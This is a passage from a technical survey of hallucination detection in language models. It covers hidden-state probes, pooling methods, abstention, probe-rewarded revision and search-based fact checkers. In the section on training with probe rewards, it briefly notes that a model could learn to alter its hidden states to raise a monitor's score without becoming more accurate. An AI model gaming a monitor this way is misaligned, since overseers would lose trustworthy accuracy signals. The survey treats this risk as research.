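If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B might be 4,096 × 16 and A 16 × 4,096, so together they contain only about 131,000. Training changes A and B along with the probe, which makes the hidden states of true and false entities easier to tell apart.

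But the model also uses these hidden states to write, so the adapters change its text. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty can be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, or the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The table shows both for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answer to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

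| Version | AUROC on LongFact | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The main results use the version in the third row, which made the model clearly worse at answering. The KL penalty avoids nearly all of that damage and lowers AUROC by only 0.004, so a usable version should be about as accurate as the published results.

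Obeso and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence that some adapters also seemed to make the model more cautious. When asked to name a referee, Llama-3.3-70B with adapters still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the name.

### Results on long and short answers

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity here is the surprisal of a token on a different scale.

| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
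|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Adapter probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, at a 10% false positive rate, the adapter probe caught about 72% of the false entities, the linear probe about 65%, and semantic entropy 39%.

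Obeso and colleagues also took the maximum over each span for entropy and perplexity, so the probes' lead on long text comes from the trained classifier, not the maximum. The classifier was trained on about 25,000 labeled answers, whereas the uncertainty scores need none. But the gain isn't limited to familiar prompts, since the probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact without training on any HealthBench answers. Probes for three other models, each trained on only 2,000 labeled answers, still reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact with a linear probe and 0.87 to 0.89 with adapters.

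The MATH result is surprising because the solutions contain no entities of the kind the probes learned from. A solution's score is the highest score among its tokens. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, which offer more chances for a high score, so length may explain part of the result.

The case for training a linear probe is much stronger for long text than for short answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.85 on LongFact, compared with 0.76 for perplexity, the best uncertainty measure. On short answers, entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH, 0.852 to 0.845. The adapter probe beat these methods on both short-answer datasets.

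A small neural network might do better than a linear probe. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* compares the two on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, scoring single tokens. The neural network had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe, but its recall at a 10% false positive rate was only 0.70, compared with 0.69. On HealthBench, the linear probe had the slightly higher AUROC. The recall figures are the safer evidence, because the paper gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy in every row where it reports both. These are different measures, so one column is almost certainly wrong.

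### What the comparison leaves out

Semantic entropy is the only method in the main table that samples several outputs. For long text, the researchers cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten short continuations and measured how far their meanings differed. This is a fairly weak form of sampling because the continuations start from the answer's own text, so a mistake in an earlier sentence can influence all ten. Continuations with different meanings may also all be correct, as with the five professions of Katherine Ryan.

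The table omits the simplest method that worked well in other studies, counting how many newly sampled answers support a claim. That method beat token uncertainty by nearly 0.2 in Fan and colleagues' comparison, while the linear probe beats entropy by 0.16 here. The two studies used different units and labels, so these gaps don't show which method is better, but they give no reason to think that token probes outperform sampling in general.

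Obeso and colleagues tested one single-token method on long text. They picked sentences whose labeled entities were either all supported or all false and asked the model, within the same conversation, whether each sentence contained a hallucination. Using the "Yes" or "No" reply as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the model on this question with adapters barely helped. This is good evidence against relying on a model's own judgment for long text. However, the main table has no probe that reads only the last token of each entity, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from scoring every token.

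The labels raise a further problem. Suppose 30 of 100 marked entities are really false. At the error rates from the planted-error check, Claude would label all 30 as false, along with 15.8% of the 70 true ones, or about 11. Only 73% of its "false" labels would then be correct. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the detector's scores, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of just:

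0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.87

The adapter probe scored 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++, possibly because a larger share of the entities is false. The limit rises to 0.90 when 39% are false. Claude might also make fewer mistakes on real answers, but Obeso and colleagues think text from Wikipedia is probably easier to verify. The remaining explanation is that the probe's scores tend to match Claude's mistakes, which is also a risk with the automatic labels for claim probes.

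### Training on short answers or on another model's text

Labeling trivia answers takes far less work than labeling long ones, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether probes could be trained on trivia alone. On LongFact, linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, however many examples they had. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. Srey and colleagues' claim probes also did poorly on long text when trained on short answers.

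Probes lose less performance when they check another model's answers. Across five models, a probe's AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower when its model read another model's answer instead of its own. A probe can therefore check answers from a model whose hidden states are private, but this requires running a second model over the text, which a probe inside the writing model avoids.

Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although their adapters also had more trainable parameters. All probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text contains true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't recognize them as true. If they are right, a probe on a small open model will often flag true statements from the strongest models as hallucinations.

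Labeled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did almost equally well whether it was trained on labeled answers from Llama-3.1-8B or from Mistral itself, with differences of at most 0.02. A new model may therefore not need its own set of expensive labels.

### Stopping an answer partway

Scores computed as the model writes can also trigger an action. Obeso and colleagues stopped the model as soon as any token scored above a threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The table gives the number of correct and wrong answers per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.5, calculated from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

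| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, stopping removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Half of the remaining answers were wrong. Obeso and colleagues conclude that stopping removes too many correct answers for practical use.

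The same rule would be far worse for long answers, because a single false alarm stops the whole answer, and at a 10% false positive rate most long answers would trigger at least one. Marking or revising the doubtful passage makes more sense.

### Revising passages and training on the scores

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a system that revises doubtful passages. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their system uses Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and handles each answer as follows:

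1. A localization probe finds the spans that contain a checkable entity or claim.
2. A classification probe scores each span, using the hidden states of all its tokens.
3. If a score is at least 0.7, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the statement.
4. The software inserts the retraction or correction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

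To train the probes, the researchers collected nearly 77,000 answers to LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled about five million spans, or 65 per answer. That is several times the 13 or 14 spans per answer in the Llama data, so the instructions given to the annotator strongly affect what counts as an entity.

The first step matters because a detector in real use has no annotator to mark the spans. Obeso and colleagues computed their AUROCs on spans that Claude had already marked, and Prasad and colleagues' classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on spans that Gemini had marked. When their system had to find the spans itself, in text from the trained model, it caught 56% to 61% of the errors, and 85% to 88% of its flags were correct. This is still useful, but most readers would expect more from an AUROC of 0.94. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination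 Detection* (2026) likewise notes that hidden-state probes score lower when they have to locate each error than when they judge a whole response.

A model that detects an error can't always fix it. Before any further training, Gemma tried to correct about half of the false statements, but only 15% of those corrections succeeded. It did better at retractions, withdrawing the right claim 69% of the time.

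Prasad and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and learns to favor those that earn a high reward. The main part of the reward came from two more probes, one estimating whether a correction had worked and the other whether a retraction had. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check each revision with web search.

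The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It wrote 32 candidate revisions for each flagged statement and used the probes to choose one. The 58% has three parts:

- The trained model made fewer errors in its first draft (10 points).
- After a revision appeared in the text, the model made fewer errors in the rest of the answer (35 points).
- The revisions fixed or retracted existing errors (13 points).

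Only the first part is a change in how the model writes without help. Much of the rest comes from monitoring, since the untrained model had a reduction of roughly 31% when given the same monitor and inserted revisions. A retracted error also counts as resolved, even though the false statement stays in the answer. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so errors it misses affect both.

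The model made 63.4 checkable statements per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not lower its error count by making far fewer statements.

A model rewarded for a probe's score may learn to change its hidden states to raise the score without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. After training, the reward probes ranked revisions about as well on the trained model as on the original. In tests on other behaviors, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) found that the original probe mostly kept working if training didn't adjust the model directly through the probe's score. Where it stopped working, a newly trained linear probe usually recovered the information.

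### Separate detectors for errors in reasoning

Token-level detection doesn't require access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate detectors, called TokenHD, that read a finished text and score every token. They started from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They targeted errors in mathematical reasoning because they expect search tools to deal with most factual errors.

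Four language models labeled the training data by marking the faulty passages in solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. Averaging their labels gave poor results because the weaker models' labels diluted those of the stronger ones. Min and colleagues instead learned a weight for each labeler by comparing its labels with those of GPT-5 and o3 on a small sample. This raised the F1 of the combined labels from 60 to 78 out of 100.

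Faulty tokens are rare, so the loss gives them more weight. If 5% of the tokens are faulty, each faulty token has a weight of 0.95 and each correct one a weight of 0.05. Both groups then have the same total weight, since 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05.

The table shows results on Math-500, a set of competition problems. The first column is the token-level F1 on solutions with errors, and the second is the share of tokens in correct solutions that a detector leaves unflagged.

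| Detector | F1 on faulty solutions | Unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4 | 99.9% |

Larger detectors were only slightly better at finding errors here, but they raised fewer false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can flag many tokens in a long solution. If the 0.6B detector flags 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, a correct 400-token solution contains about 20 flagged tokens.

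The test set leaves out some difficult cases: solutions with a wrong final answer but no error that the labelers could identify. A solution counted as correct only if the labelers found no error and the final answer was right, and as faulty only if they could point to an error.

Transfer was weaker than for Obeso and colleagues' probes. After training on mathematics alone, the 8B detector had F1 scores of 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding programming examples raised these to 74 and 70. On mathematical solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash, the F1 was 41, and adding examples from that model raised it only to 42. A detector without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer may depend more on the style of the errors in its training data. Min and colleagues didn't test biographies or other long factual answers, so TokenHD adds little evidence on factual errors.

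### False relations between real entities

Many factual errors state a false relationship between real things. "Henri Becquerel was a student of Marie Curie" is false, but both people existed and both names fit a text about early research on radioactivity. Neither name is more wrong than the other, so an annotator could mark either one, the whole sentence or nothing.

Scoring during writing makes this harder. When the model writes "Becquerel", it hasn't said anything false yet, and the hidden state is computed before the later words exist. If the annotator marks "Henri Becquerel" as the false entity, the label trains the probe to recognize an error that hasn't happened yet. A claim probe avoids this because it scores the finished statement.

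Obeso and colleagues call relational errors the core limitation of their approach. Their labels cover some of these errors. Claude can mark a single entity that is clearly wrong in its context, like "University of Vienna" in a sentence about where Curie taught. It also marked some whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But 90% of the marked spans have 13 tokens or fewer, so long phrases are a small part of the training data. The researchers found similar AUROCs for dates, people and organizations but didn't report a separate figure for relational errors.

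*QuCo-RAG* (2025), a different kind of detector, gives some idea of how common such errors can be. It flags a statement if its two entities never occur together in the model's training text. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, it caught about half of the false sentences in a sample of wrong answers. Of the false sentences it missed, 59% to 68% linked entities that do occur together but gave the wrong relation between them. These made up about 30% of all the false sentences. The questions are about links between entities, so the share may be lower in biographies. A token probe may catch some of these errors, because the hidden states it reads reflect the earlier words of the sentence as well as the two names.

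## Probes that read the whole response

To train a token probe, researchers need labels that mark which words are wrong. A probe that gives the whole response one score needs only one label per response, such as whether the final answer matches a reference, and many question sets already supply these labels. However, it is difficult to turn hundreds of hidden states into one score. In *LAFaCT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe on one token gives an incomplete view of the text, while combining all tokens equally dilutes the few that matter.

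### Mean and maximum pooling

Pooling combines the vectors or scores of many tokens into one. For a response of T tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_T, the two simplest forms are:

mean pooling: h̄ = (1/T) Σᵢ hᵢ

max pooling: mⱼ = max hᵢⱼ, taking the maximum over all tokens i

Here hᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the hidden state of token i. For each j, max pooling takes the highest value across tokens, so the pooled vector can contain numbers from different tokens. A probe then scores the pooled vector.

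Another option is to score every token first and then pool the scores. If the probe is a plain weighted sum, averaging gives the same result in either order, but taking the maximum can give different results. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum is 3. Taking the maximum of the hidden states in each dimension first gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so the first token's high score is lost.

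The mean has trouble with long answers. If ten of 500 tokens are false and each scores higher than normal by an amount δ, the mean rises by:

(10/500) δ = 0.02 δ

Whether 2% is enough depends on how much the mean varies between correct answers. Suppose token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and false tokens score 2 higher. The mean of 500 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and ten false tokens (2%) raise it by 0.04. If the scores are normally distributed, this gives an AUROC of about 0.74. But answers differ in topic and style, which can shift all the scores in an answer together. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC falls to about 0.55, and averaging over longer answers doesn't remove them.

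The maximum keeps the signal, because one high score is enough to flag the answer. The cost is false alarms. If each token in a correct answer has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 tokens is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

If a detector flags an answer whenever any token scores above a threshold, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token means it wrongly flags about 1% of correct ten-token answers. To flag no more than 10% of correct 500-token answers, it would need a rate of about 0.02% per token. Neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figures are probably less extreme, but a threshold that works for short answers will still be too low for long ones.

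Learned attention is a compromise between the two. Training finds a vector u that determines how much weight each token gets:

aᵢ = exp(u · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · hⱼ)

pooled vector = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

If u · h is the same for every token, the weighted average equals the mean. If it is higher by 3 for the ten false tokens, they get 29% of the total weight, and if it is higher by 5, they get 75%. But the probe has to learn which tokens to weight more heavily from labels that apply only to whole responses.

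### Choosing a few tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which only groups of items have labels. Each response is a group of tokens. The method assumes that a correct response contains no bad tokens and that a wrong one contains a few. Their detector, HaMI, works as follows:

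1. A small neural network f gives every token a score based on its hidden state at one layer.
2. The software averages the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of the response length, rounded down, plus one. This average, s, is the score of the response.
3. Training raises s for wrong responses and lowers it for correct ones, by minimizing 1 − s(wrong) + s(correct).
4. A further penalty, (f(hᵢ) − f(hᵢ₋₁))², keeps the scores of neighboring tokens close together.

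Lowering the highest scores in correct responses matters because those tokens look suspicious but aren't wrong. The rule for k, the number of highest scores averaged, suits short text. It gives k = 2 for a ten-token answer but k = 51 for a 500-token answer, where ten false tokens would supply at most a fifth of the scores averaged.

The full version of HaMI also multiplies each hidden state by a number that depends on how many of six sampled answers agree in meaning. This makes it partly a sampling method, so it needs extra computation to generate those answers.

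LAFaCT, Wang and colleagues' detector, chooses the tokens in a separate step:

1. A small classifier learns to predict whether a response is correct from the last token's hidden state at the middle layer.
2. A technique called DeepLIFT traces this prediction back to the tokens of the response. It compares the prediction for the real text with the prediction for meaningless padding tokens, then divides the difference among the inputs.
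3. The software converts each token's contribution into a share of the total and keeps the top tokens until their shares add up to 80%.
4. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step in both directions, turns the hidden states of these tokens into one vector.
5. The software compares this vector with those of the training responses. It classifies the response by whether its five nearest correct examples or its five nearest wrong ones are more similar on average.

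LAFaCT starts from a last-token classifier when it selects tokens, so the selection might also miss an error that leaves no trace in the last hidden state. Wang and colleagues found that LAFaCT's results hardly changed when they replaced this classifier with other designs, including some that use all tokens.

### Reading the grid of layers and tokens

HaMI and LAFaCT each use one layer. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Token Probes* that a layer and token position that suit one model can work less well for another. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token position, using the first three and last three tokens of each answer. On questions about which actor played a role, the best probe for Mistral-7B was at the first token in a middle layer. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the end of the answer worked better, and using Mistral's best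 position lowered AUROC by about 0.07.

Their detector, ACT-ViT, takes in the hidden states of every token at every layer:

1. The software arranges the hidden states in a grid with one row per layer and one column per token, much like the pixels of an image.
2. Max pooling shrinks the grid to eight rows and 100 columns.
3. A linear map shortens each hidden state to a common length. Each language model has its own map, which lets one detector learn from several models.
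4. A vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, divides the grid into patches, combines them by attention and returns one probability.

The pooling in step 2 saves a lot of memory. Without it, a 512-token answer takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, given 50 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may discard useful signals. Most of their answers were short enough that no tokens had to be combined, but a 500-token answer would have five tokens combined in each column.

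Cross-layer attention probing (CLAP) sounds similar but is still a single-token method, so it tests whether using more layers helps rather than more tokens. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) take the last token's hidden states from all layers, reduce each to 128 numbers, and treat them as a sequence. A small transformer with one or two layers learns which of them to attend to, and a linear classifier produces the score.

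A probe's performance depends on how it combines the layers. On TriviaQA with Llama-7B, max pooling over the layers gave an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.820 for both CLAP and a linear probe on the last layer. Joining the shortened hidden states end to end, without attention, gave 0.827. Attention helped mainly when Suresh and colleagues tested on a different kind of question, but the AUROC for Llama-7B was still below 0.6 there.

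Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, compress the grid with much simpler mathematics. For each of nine middle layers, their method, LOTUS, summarizes the tokens by the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles of every number in the hidden state. It also takes percentiles of the changes from layer to layer. Each summary X is a table with a row per layer, which two smaller matrices reduce to a core G:

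G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

For Qwen2.5-7B, this shrinks the table of maximums from 9 × 3,584 numbers to 5 × 64. The method chooses U_L and U_F without labels, to preserve as much of the variation in X as possible. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then classifies the 896 numbers from all the summaries.

Using the maximum alone, instead of the full set of summaries, reduced AUROC by less than 0.01 in all eight tests. The percentiles would be a poor guide to rare errors in long text, because ten false tokens are 2% of a 500-token answer and barely move the 95th percentile. In Sharma and colleagues' answers, which had at most 64 tokens, a five-token error could move it.

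### Gains over a single token

The table compares these detectors with trained probes that read one position. Each range covers several models or question sets, and LAFaCT's two figures are for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. LOTUS is missing because Sharma and colleagues didn't test it against a trained single-position probe.

| Detector | Responses | Baseline | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaMI | Factual questions, 10 to 17.5 tokens on average | Last token | 0.007 to 0.030 |
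| LAFaCT | TruthfulQA, at most 128 tokens | Last token | 0.036 and 0.047 |
| LAFaCT | School math problems, over 100 tokens on average | Last token | 0.049 and 0.057 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on one question set | Short answers and labels for movie reviews | Best of six positions | −0.010 to 0.075 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all 15 sets | Same as above | Best of six positions | −0.006 to 0.071 |
| CLAP | Short answers and brief reasoning | Last token, last layer | 0.001 to 0.025 |

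Most of the gains are small, and HaMI's are close to what chance could produce. With about 400 test questions, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.02, although part of this error cancels when two detectors score the same answers. Niu and colleagues suggest that choosing tokens helps more as answers get longer, but their gains show no clear trend: 0.007 at 10 tokens, 0.030 at 13.5, 0.012 at 15 and 0.022 at 17.5.

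In HaMI, sampling contributed more than the choice of tokens. Removing the sampling signal lowered the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.043 in the same four tests. The last-token version apparently kept that signal, and it beat token selection without sampling in three of the four tests. Niu and colleagues compared HaMI without sampling to SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's last-token classifier, on three models and four question sets. HaMI's gain was between 0.002 and 0.023 in 10 of the 12 cases, and 0.065 and 0.093 in the other two, both with Llama-3.3-70B.

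The baseline for ACT-ViT is demanding because it is a probe at the best of the six positions, chosen in hindsight. When both detectors were trained on the same question set, ACT-ViT led by 0.017 on average and was slightly behind in four of 15 cases. Training it on all 15 sets raised the average lead to 0.028, so a good part of its advantage comes from extra data that an ordinary probe can't use. The version trained on one set led a probe on the last token alone by 0.034, but the probe could close about half of that gap by using a better fixed position.

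A plain neural network on the same pooled grid did worse than the best single position in 14 of the 15 cases, so access to more hidden states wasn't enough by itself. A detector that takes the whole grid as input has far more parameters to fit and can easily learn patterns that don't carry over to the test set.

None of the four studies includes a probe on the exact answer tokens, which was the best position in Orgad and colleagues' experiments. Bar-Shalom and colleagues largely followed that study's setup, so the two sets of results can be compared roughly. On trivia, the exact-answer probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B, while ACT-ViT trained on one set reached 0.83 and 0.84. However, the last-token probe for Mistral scored 0.71 in one study and 0.77 in the other, so small differences between the studies may not be meaningful. ACT-ViT seems to do about as well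 as a probe at the right token, and it doesn't need another model to find that token.

How researchers split the data can affect a detector's score more than any gain in the table. Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers to each question. When they split the answers at random, about 94% of the training questions also appeared in the test set. This raised the AUROC of LOTUS by 0.02 to 0.12 compared with a split where no question appeared in both sets. The overlap can help a detector score higher because it can recognize questions that the model usually gets wrong.

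They also calculated an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, ACT-ViT fell from 0.85 to 0.79 and LOTUS from 0.88 to 0.82. Most of the signal therefore concerns the answer, but some concerns the question. On the ordinary AUROC with separate questions, LOTUS beat ACT-ViT in six of eight tests, with differences from −0.03 to 0.05.

### Evidence from longer answers

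Nearly all of these responses were short. In a 12-token answer with a three-token error, the error makes up a quarter of the text, so even a plain average keeps much of the signal. The last token also comes soon after the error. Gains on such answers are therefore weak evidence about gains on paragraphs, which could be larger or smaller.

LAFaCT provides the best evidence on longer text. Wang and colleagues kept the question set and model fixed and changed only which hidden states the detector used:

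| Hidden states used | TruthfulQA, Llama-2 / Llama-3 | Math, Llama-2 / Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.820 / 0.801 | 0.835 / 0.843 |
| Last token | 0.846 / 0.838 | 0.821 / 0.836 |
| Tokens that matter most to the meaning | 0.850 / 0.854 | 0.843 / 0.863 |
| Tokens chosen by DeepLIFT | 0.882 / 0.885 | 0.871 / 0.893 |

Using all tokens did worse than using the last one on TruthfulQA and only slightly better on the longer math solutions. The clear gains came from selecting tokens. The math result is more reliable because each run had about 1,000 test problems, compared with about 200 questions for TruthfulQA. But unlike a biography, a math solution ends with a final answer, and its label depends only on whether that answer is right.

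The medical questions in MedQuad, whose answers also averaged over 100 tokens, are closer to ordinary long text. On these questions, LAFaCT beat HaloScope, a detector that uses the last token, by 0.041 to 0.056 on three models. MIND, which adds the mean of all hidden states to the last one, was never more than 0.016 better than HaloScope. This fits the arithmetic showing that the mean is a weak signal when most of the text is correct. The MedQuad comparison isolates the effect of token choice less well than the one in the table, because the three detectors also differ in other ways. On news summaries, LAFaCT's lead over HaloScope was 0.012 to 0.031.

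The longest texts were the 238 GPT-3 biographies from Manakul and colleagues' study, but the detectors scored each sentence in them separately. The hidden states came from Llama-2-7B or a Qwen2.5 model. For finding false sentences, the areas under the precision-recall curve with the two models were 0.90 and 0.92 for LAFaCT, and 0.90 and 0.91 for MIND. MIND was slightly ahead with both models for finding true sentences. HaloScope scored 0.87 for finding false sentences and 0.58 for finding true ones, but the paper lists exactly these same figures for both models, which suggests a copying error.

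On the longest texts, careful selection added at most 0.015 to a detector that uses the mean and the last token. Manakul and colleagues' yes-or-no check against 20 sampled answers had scored 0.93 for false sentences and 0.67 for true ones on the full dataset. The check did slightly better than LAFaCT on both tasks and needed no labeled training data.

Selection doesn't fully prevent dilution either. Wang and colleagues describe a math problem in which a soup costs $3 and a sandwich costs three times as much. The model tripled the price of two soups and got $18 for the sandwich instead of $9. LAFaCT gave the calculation tokens high importance but still classified the solution as correct. Wang and colleagues think the many correct steps probably outweighed the one mistake, even though the solution was only a few sentences long.

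### New questions and new models

A detector in real use must handle questions unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained on four question sets and tested on the fifth. LAFaCT's average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and HaloScope's from 0.83 to 0.66. SAR, the weighted surprisal score, needs no training and averaged about 0.7, higher than every trained detector except LAFaCT. SAR's average is uncertain because the paper lists two different MedQuad scores for it.

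HaMI also transferred better than SAPLMA, by 7% to 9%. In both studies the lead was larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which may be a good reason to prefer these detectors. It's unclear whether the choice of tokens caused the better transfer, because neither study tested token selection alone on new question sets. HaMI also used its sampling signal, and Wang and colleagues attribute LAFaCT's transfer to a training objective that makes the vectors of correct responses point in similar directions, and does the same for wrong responses.

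ACT-ViT's main advantage may be that it transfers well to a new language model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on two models, froze everything except the linear map, and fitted a new map for the third model. It beat the single-position probes in 13 of 15 cases, even though those probes were trained directly on the new model. Fitting the map still requires labeled answers from the new model, and they didn't test how few would be enough. They did test this for new question sets on models already in ACT-ViT's training data. With Mistral-7B and a new set of multi-step questions, ACT-ViT needed only 1,000 labeled answers to beat a probe trained on 10,000.

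Once the hidden states are available, these detectors use little compute. ACT-ViT takes about 10 microseconds per answer. LAFaCT adds 6% to 8% to generation time, mostly for tracing the prediction back to the tokens, whereas a sampling check more than doubled generation time.

### One score for a partly wrong answer

A single score for the whole response doesn't show where the error is, so the reader of a flagged answer still has to check every claim. HaMI computes a score for every token, but Niu and colleagues didn't measure how often the highest scores fall on the false words. LAFaCT's importance values can't locate errors either, because they mark tokens that influence the prediction in either direction. In a correct answer about a quotation, the highlighted words included the true phrase "misattributed to Einstein".

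It is unclear how to label an answer that is partly right. For MedQuad and the summaries, Wang and colleagues used AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text agrees with a reference. A medical answer counted as correct if its rating was above 0.3, but a summary needed 0.9, so a text rated 0.6 would count as correct in one test and as a hallucination in the other. They chose these cutoffs to keep the numbers of correct and wrong responses similar. Changing the cutoff also changed LAFaCT's AUROC, which fell from 0.79 to 0.74 on summaries when the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.9, but increased from 0.89 to 0.92 on conversational questions when the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

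A lenient label causes a particular problem for HaMI because its training assumes that every token in a correct response is fine. If a biography with two wrong dates counts as correct, training lowers the scores of those dates and teaches the detector to ignore such errors. A strict label avoids this but becomes uninformative as answers get longer, because most long answers contain at least one error.

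Researchers could instead train a detector to predict the share of claims that are false. That would remove the arbitrary cutoff, but it would require labeling every claim, which response-level training avoids.

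## Checking the answer against documents and search results

The detectors described so far depend on what a model has learned, so a popular myth like the one about Einstein failing mathematics can get past them. Text from outside the model can correct such errors. Most checkers that use outside text extract the claims from an answer, look for evidence on each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it.

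### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a score. If A is the list of atomic claims in an answer y, and C is a source such as Wikipedia, then:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ I(a), summing over all claims a in A

I(a) is 1 if C supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't, so f(y) is the share of supported claims. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong profession.

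Min and colleagues first paid freelancers to check AI-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 for an answer with 26 to 41 claims. When two freelancers labeled the same text, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time. ChatGPT's biographies had a FActScore (the average share of claims supported by Wikipedia) of 58%.

The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, puts them in a prompt with the claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. Human labels gave InstructGPT a FActScore of 43%. ChatGPT's estimate was 82% when it judged the claims without the passages and 48% when it had them.

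For each of the three systems tested, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score. That is good enough for ranking models, but it is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the average. For example, random guessing would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points, while one version with retrieved passages missed it by 14.

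SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google, which made the method usable beyond biographies. For each claim, a language model:

1. rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone;
2. decides whether the claim is relevant to the question;
3. writes up to five search queries and reads the results;
4. gives a verdict.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls to check one relevant claim, eight to the language model and five to the search engine. An answer with 25 such claims could therefore take up to 325 calls.

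VeriScore (2024) argues that SAFE's relevance check also throws out claims worth checking. Its own checker has no such step and extracts only verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences to fill in missing context.

### Checkers that search less

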